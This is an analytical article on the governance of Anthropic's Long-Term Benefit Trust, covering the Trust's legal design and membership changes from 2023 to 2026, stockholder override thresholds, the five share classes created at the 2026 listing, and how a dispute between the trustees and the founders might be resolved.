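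Anthropic wanted a majority of directors to be chosen by people who would not profit from the company's success. These people's role was to deal with extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test a model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a foreign government, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to interfere in everyday business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together.

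Taking away a trustee's financial stake removes a reason to favor profit, but it doesn't supply a reason to favor the public, so the trustees' own motives have to supply it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### How the Trust works

Anthropic had written an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers.

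The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as the children of the person who set it up, can take the trustees to court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows to exist for a goal instead of for particular people. It shares Anthropic's goal of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found that the company's original goal, in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Both versions are so broad that two honest trustees could disagree about nearly any decision.

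The trustees hold no Anthropic stock and take no share of its profits, and the company pays them only for their service. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. They serve one-year terms, which, according to Morley and colleagues, ensure that their peers review them often. A trustee who falls out with the other four could therefore be gone within a year, but no outsider can remove a trustee whom the others like.

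The Trust's main power comes from Class T, a class of stock that only it holds. At first this stock let the Trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it wanted the delay so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design, and because it thought young companies run better with fewer people to consult.

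Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) interprets these as including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to another party and the sale of a majority of the company's shares. The Trust can't veto these actions. It can ask the directors it elected to vote against them, but this helps only if the matter comes before the board and those directors agree.

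A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information they reasonably need for the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse if the request would expose confidential customer information or take effort far out of proportion to the benefit. This right is broader than Zico Kolter's at OpenAI, which covers only what the board receives, but the trustees still have to know what to ask for.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the design. The parties entitled to sue to enforce the Trust are Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They would have strong reason to sue if trustees became so cautious that they damaged the business, but less reason if trustees neglected safety, because they would probably be making money from the neglect.

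### Trustees and directors, 2023 to 2026

The table gives the main changes in the Trust's membership and in its power over the board.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah start | Trust may elect one of five |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | |
| May 2024 | | Jay Kreps joins |
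| July 2024 | | Trust may elect two of five |
| November 2024 | | Trust may elect three of five |
| May 2025 | | Reed Hastings joins |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins; Trust may elect four of seven |
| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan joins, giving the Trust four of seven |
| May 2026 | | Kreps resigns, leaving the Trust three of six |
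| June 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; one seat is empty | Kreps's seat is still empty |

The Trust was slow to use its rights. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but its directors did not become a majority until 17 months later, on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The dates on which the Trust could fill a second and third seat come from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the company's founding document.

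The size of the board may explain part of the delay. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sat on the five-member board, along with Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. The Trust's third seat would have left only two for the other directors, so to fill it the Trust would have had to replace one of the Amodeis or elect one of them itself. Enlarging the board to seven let both stay and still gave the Trust a majority. This may have been sensible, but it suggests that the trustees were in no hurry to use their power against the people running the company.

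The Trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. Kreps, who runs the data software company Confluent, resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three who were not. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October, so the board remained evenly split while Anthropic prepared for a listing, even though the Trust was entitled to elect a majority.

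The trustees were also slow to replace members who left. Matheny, who heads the research organization RAND, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Nobody joined until Fontaine in June 2025, so for more than a year the trust had three members instead of five. All three came from charities. From November 2024 they had the right to choose most of Anthropic's board, and by the time Fontaine joined they had used it to add one director, Hastings.

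Matheny and Christiano were also the two original trustees who knew most about the dangers of advanced AI. The people who came later have other strengths. Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment. By late October he had left the Trust, and so had Bahl and Robinson. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who remained:

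- Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security
- Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that month, described the trustees as people with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." The last three fields fit the current group reasonably well, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety.

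Mowshowitz judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports that view, as does the list of directors they have elected, all four of whom made their names as business executives. Anthropic could fairly reply that the trustees' job has changed. A company worth $1.5 trillion may disrupt labor markets and attract military attention, and Anthropic said it wanted Bernanke's help in anticipating how AI affects workers and economies. Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument, but to judge whether a safety test is meaningful, a trustee needs to have thought about such tests for a long time or to know someone outside the company who has.

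Christiano is probably better able to question a developer about alignment than anyone else who has served as a trustee. He now does so at Anthropic's main competitor, as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Whether the Trust has changed any decision

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The second claim goes too far if it means that the trustees can stop decisions themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise, and they can choose directors who might stop a decision.

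The release of Claude Mythos Preview is the most promising place to look for such an effect. In April 2026, the same month that the Trust's directors became a majority of the board, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, at least for a time.

The timing is weak evidence of the Trust's influence, because Anthropic's executives had their own reasons to hold the model back, including the harm to the company if criminals used it. The public record does not show that trustees asked for the restriction, that their directors pressed for it or that management had wanted a wider release. Without a recorded disagreement, nobody can tell whether the Trust influenced a decision or Anthropic would have made it anyway. OpenAI's internal disputes became public largely because Musk's lawsuit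 produced emails and sworn testimony, and Anthropic has had no such trial.

There is somewhat better evidence about who can influence safety decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, citing a Reuters report, names its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. The Trust elected Narasimhan and apparently Liddell too, though loops inferred the latter by eliminating the other seats. The Trust therefore appears to have chosen the directors who examine safety most closely.

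It is unclear how much the committee can do. Frazier looked in the prospectus for a rule on who decides whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board. If executives can release a model without a board vote, a Trust-elected majority would have to learn of the plan and step in to stop it.

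### How stockholders could override the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said in 2023 that it was not ready to hold it up as an example, so it included three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe and said the required majority would grow over time.

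It did not say how large the majority was. Critics pointed out that this made the Trust's strength impossible to judge, since a body that 60% of stockholders can abolish is much weaker than one that takes 95% to abolish. Commenters imagined an activist investor buying enough stock to abolish the Trust, replacing the managers with people who cared only about profit, and selling the stock at a gain.

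In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, which contained the missing thresholds for acting without the trustees. Until November 2025, holders of 75% of the voting power could do so, excluding nonvoting preferred stock. Majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred stock could together do the same. After that date the 75% threshold reportedly rose to 85%. Stein-Perlman wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that his concerns "all still stand in some form," but he found the Trust's other legal protections consistent with a real attempt to make it independent.

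When the threshold for changing the Trust rose from 75% to 85% of the votes, the share needed to block a change fell from just over 25% to just over 15%. That helps the Trust as long as some large stockholder wants to keep it. Excluding nonvoting stock also mattered, because Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, hold nonvoting stock.

Fortune (2026) reports that a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and Reiter, which objects to letting self-appointed guardians overrule investors, favors Anthropic's arrangement over OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. The article calls this override a "kill switch." If trustees became incompetent or dishonest, somebody could replace them. But investors are most likely to unite against the trustees over a decision that costs all of them a great deal of money, and the Trust exists so that the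 board can make such decisions.

The terms became harder to follow as the listing approached. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the private trust agreement, and noted that a voting agreement, also private, might affect how the Trust chose directors. The listing then brought another certificate and new classes of stock, so the 85% figure may not apply to the listed company.

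### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on June 1, 2026, and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. By late September, the company was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

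The shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million of them for $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion from the founders' own sales (Financer, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
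| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

The general vote decides ordinary stockholder matters and elects the other three directors. Class F is a single share, and issuing more Class A stock does not dilute it. The founders have other votes too. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Roughly 12.5 billion of Anthropic's shares remain after leaving out those of Amazon, Google and the company's public benefit fund. If all of these carry votes, the founders own about 13% of them, and their full share of the general vote is

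50.1% + 49.9% × 0.13,

or nearly 57%. Class F alone would be enough. The registration statement, as Lichtenberg quotes it, tells buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

The business partners have no general vote. Citing the final prospectus, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other firms bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. On paper, the lack of a vote protects Anthropic from the companies that supply its chips and data centers. But those suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that there is no evidence of a supplier using these rights to pressure the company.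 Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its offer to hire the staff was still enough to undo the directors' decision.

### Who would win a dispute

Suppose the trustees want to delay a new model and the founders want to release it. If all four Trust-elected directors hold office and agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three. The board could then order a delay and dismiss the chief executive if he refused. The founders' majority of the general vote would not help them, because it elects only three directors.

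If the four directors side with the founders, the trustees can replace them, but their power over one of the four seats is limited. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can object when the Trust fills the seat of one "designated" director or removes that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee objects, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

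The trustees can replace the other three directors at will. That would give them three reliable votes, but they would still lose four to three against the founders' three votes and the designated director's. To win, they would need to persuade the designated director, get the committee's approval for a new one, or win the employees' vote. If the designated director were accused of misconduct, the trustees could remove them without the committee's approval, but the committee could still object to the successor.

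Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, which can obstruct the Trust. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to keep executives off their nominating committees, but it exempts "controlled" companies. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because the Trust elects most of its board.

Class E gives employees the final word. Business Standard described it in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and the founders can't hold it. Anthropic's employees may well take safety more seriously than most stockholders do, and some joined the company for that reason. But they also own or expect to own a lot of its stock, and they work for the founders. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, 97% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. A vote at Anthropic would be calmer, since nobody would have to threaten to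 quit, and a secret ballot might produce a different result. Employees would still be asked to side with trustees most of them have probably never met, against the founders.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is right about the board in an important sense, because they can keep the trustees from assembling a majority as long as the designated director agrees with them. But they can't choose the Trust's other three directors, and they would lose if all four opposed them.

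An empty seat also favors the founders. With Kreps's seat vacant, the three directors elected by the Trust could tie with the other three but not outvote them. Under the rules before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat, and loops urged them to do so promptly.

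Either the founders or four directors elected by the Trust could block some decisions, such as merging with another company or dropping the public purpose. The directors could refuse to propose the change, and the founders could refuse to approve it. The founders also cannot use their 50.1% alone to strip Class T of its powers, because the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, would have to consent.

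The founders' voting power has also made the supermajority override hard for investors to use without the founders' help. If Class F counts toward the required majority, outside investors have at most 49.9% of the vote. If only Class A counts and the threshold is still 85%, the founders' 13% is just short of a veto, so nearly every other stockholder would have to vote for the change if the founders opposed it.

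### What happens as founders leave

The seven founders vote the Class F share together, and a majority of those who remain decides how to use it. That majority is four people today, but it would be three with five founders left and two with three left. If the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, were among the last three, they could control the general vote together. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A stock, so the other stockholders decide.

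Class F disappears if the number of founders still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board would also become staggered, with three groups of about equal size serving three-year terms, so that about a third of the seats came up for election each year. Companies once used staggered boards to ward off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have given them up because they make directors less responsive to stockholders. KSL connects Anthropic's plan to its fear of its AI falling into the wrong hands.

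Class T has no expiry date, so the Trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. That may overstate what trustees who don't manage the company can do, but they would have more influence than they do now, because no group of founders would hold the remaining seats or command the loyalty of the staff. The quality of the trustees would therefore matter most when those chosen by Anthropic's first board might all have left.

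Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T stock. If it ended up with someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, the same duties that Anthropic considered inadequate in 2023.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic justifies Class F by arguing that investors are the greatest danger to its mission and that the founders are, in the filing's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. The founders own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Under one share, one vote, every gift would weaken their control, and a founder who feared what investors might do would have a principled excuse for giving less. That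 excuse no longer applies under Class F, because each founder can give away as much as 98% of their shares and still have a say.

A more specific argument is that Class F protects the Trust as well as the founders, as long as the founders believe in the mission. The Trust already prevented investors from electing a majority of the board, but it had no vote on stockholder matters. Without Class F, investors with enough Class A stock could approve an amendment or a sale once the board had proposed it, and over the years they might gather the supermajority needed to weaken the Trust. The founders can now block both.

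The case against it starts from the same facts. The founders have separated control from ownership more completely than an ordinary founder with a large stake, so they would lose less if their bad judgment lowered the share price. They may also keep the votes on shares they give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Dario Amodei votes the stock of two charities. Class F also has no fixed end date and could last for decades if three founders stay.

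Founder control is fairly common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, and that such companies have historically beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Those figures should reassure Anthropic's investors, but they don't measure whether founders make good decisions about dangerous technology.

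By that standard Anthropic's arrangement is better than SpaceX's, where Musk's own shares elect most of the board and nobody else can remove him. Anthropic's founders elect a minority of directors, and in principle the majority, chosen by others, could dismiss any of them from management. But the arrangement is much better at resisting investors than at resisting the founders. Class F and the Trust both protect against pressure from investors. If the founders start to put growth ahead of safety, the only internal check is the Trust, which took 17 months to use its right to a majority. Its deciding seat is also subject to review by a committee that includes a founder.

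Anthropic could easily fix that last weakness by letting only outside directors decide when to call an employee vote. The vote would still be a check on reckless trustees.
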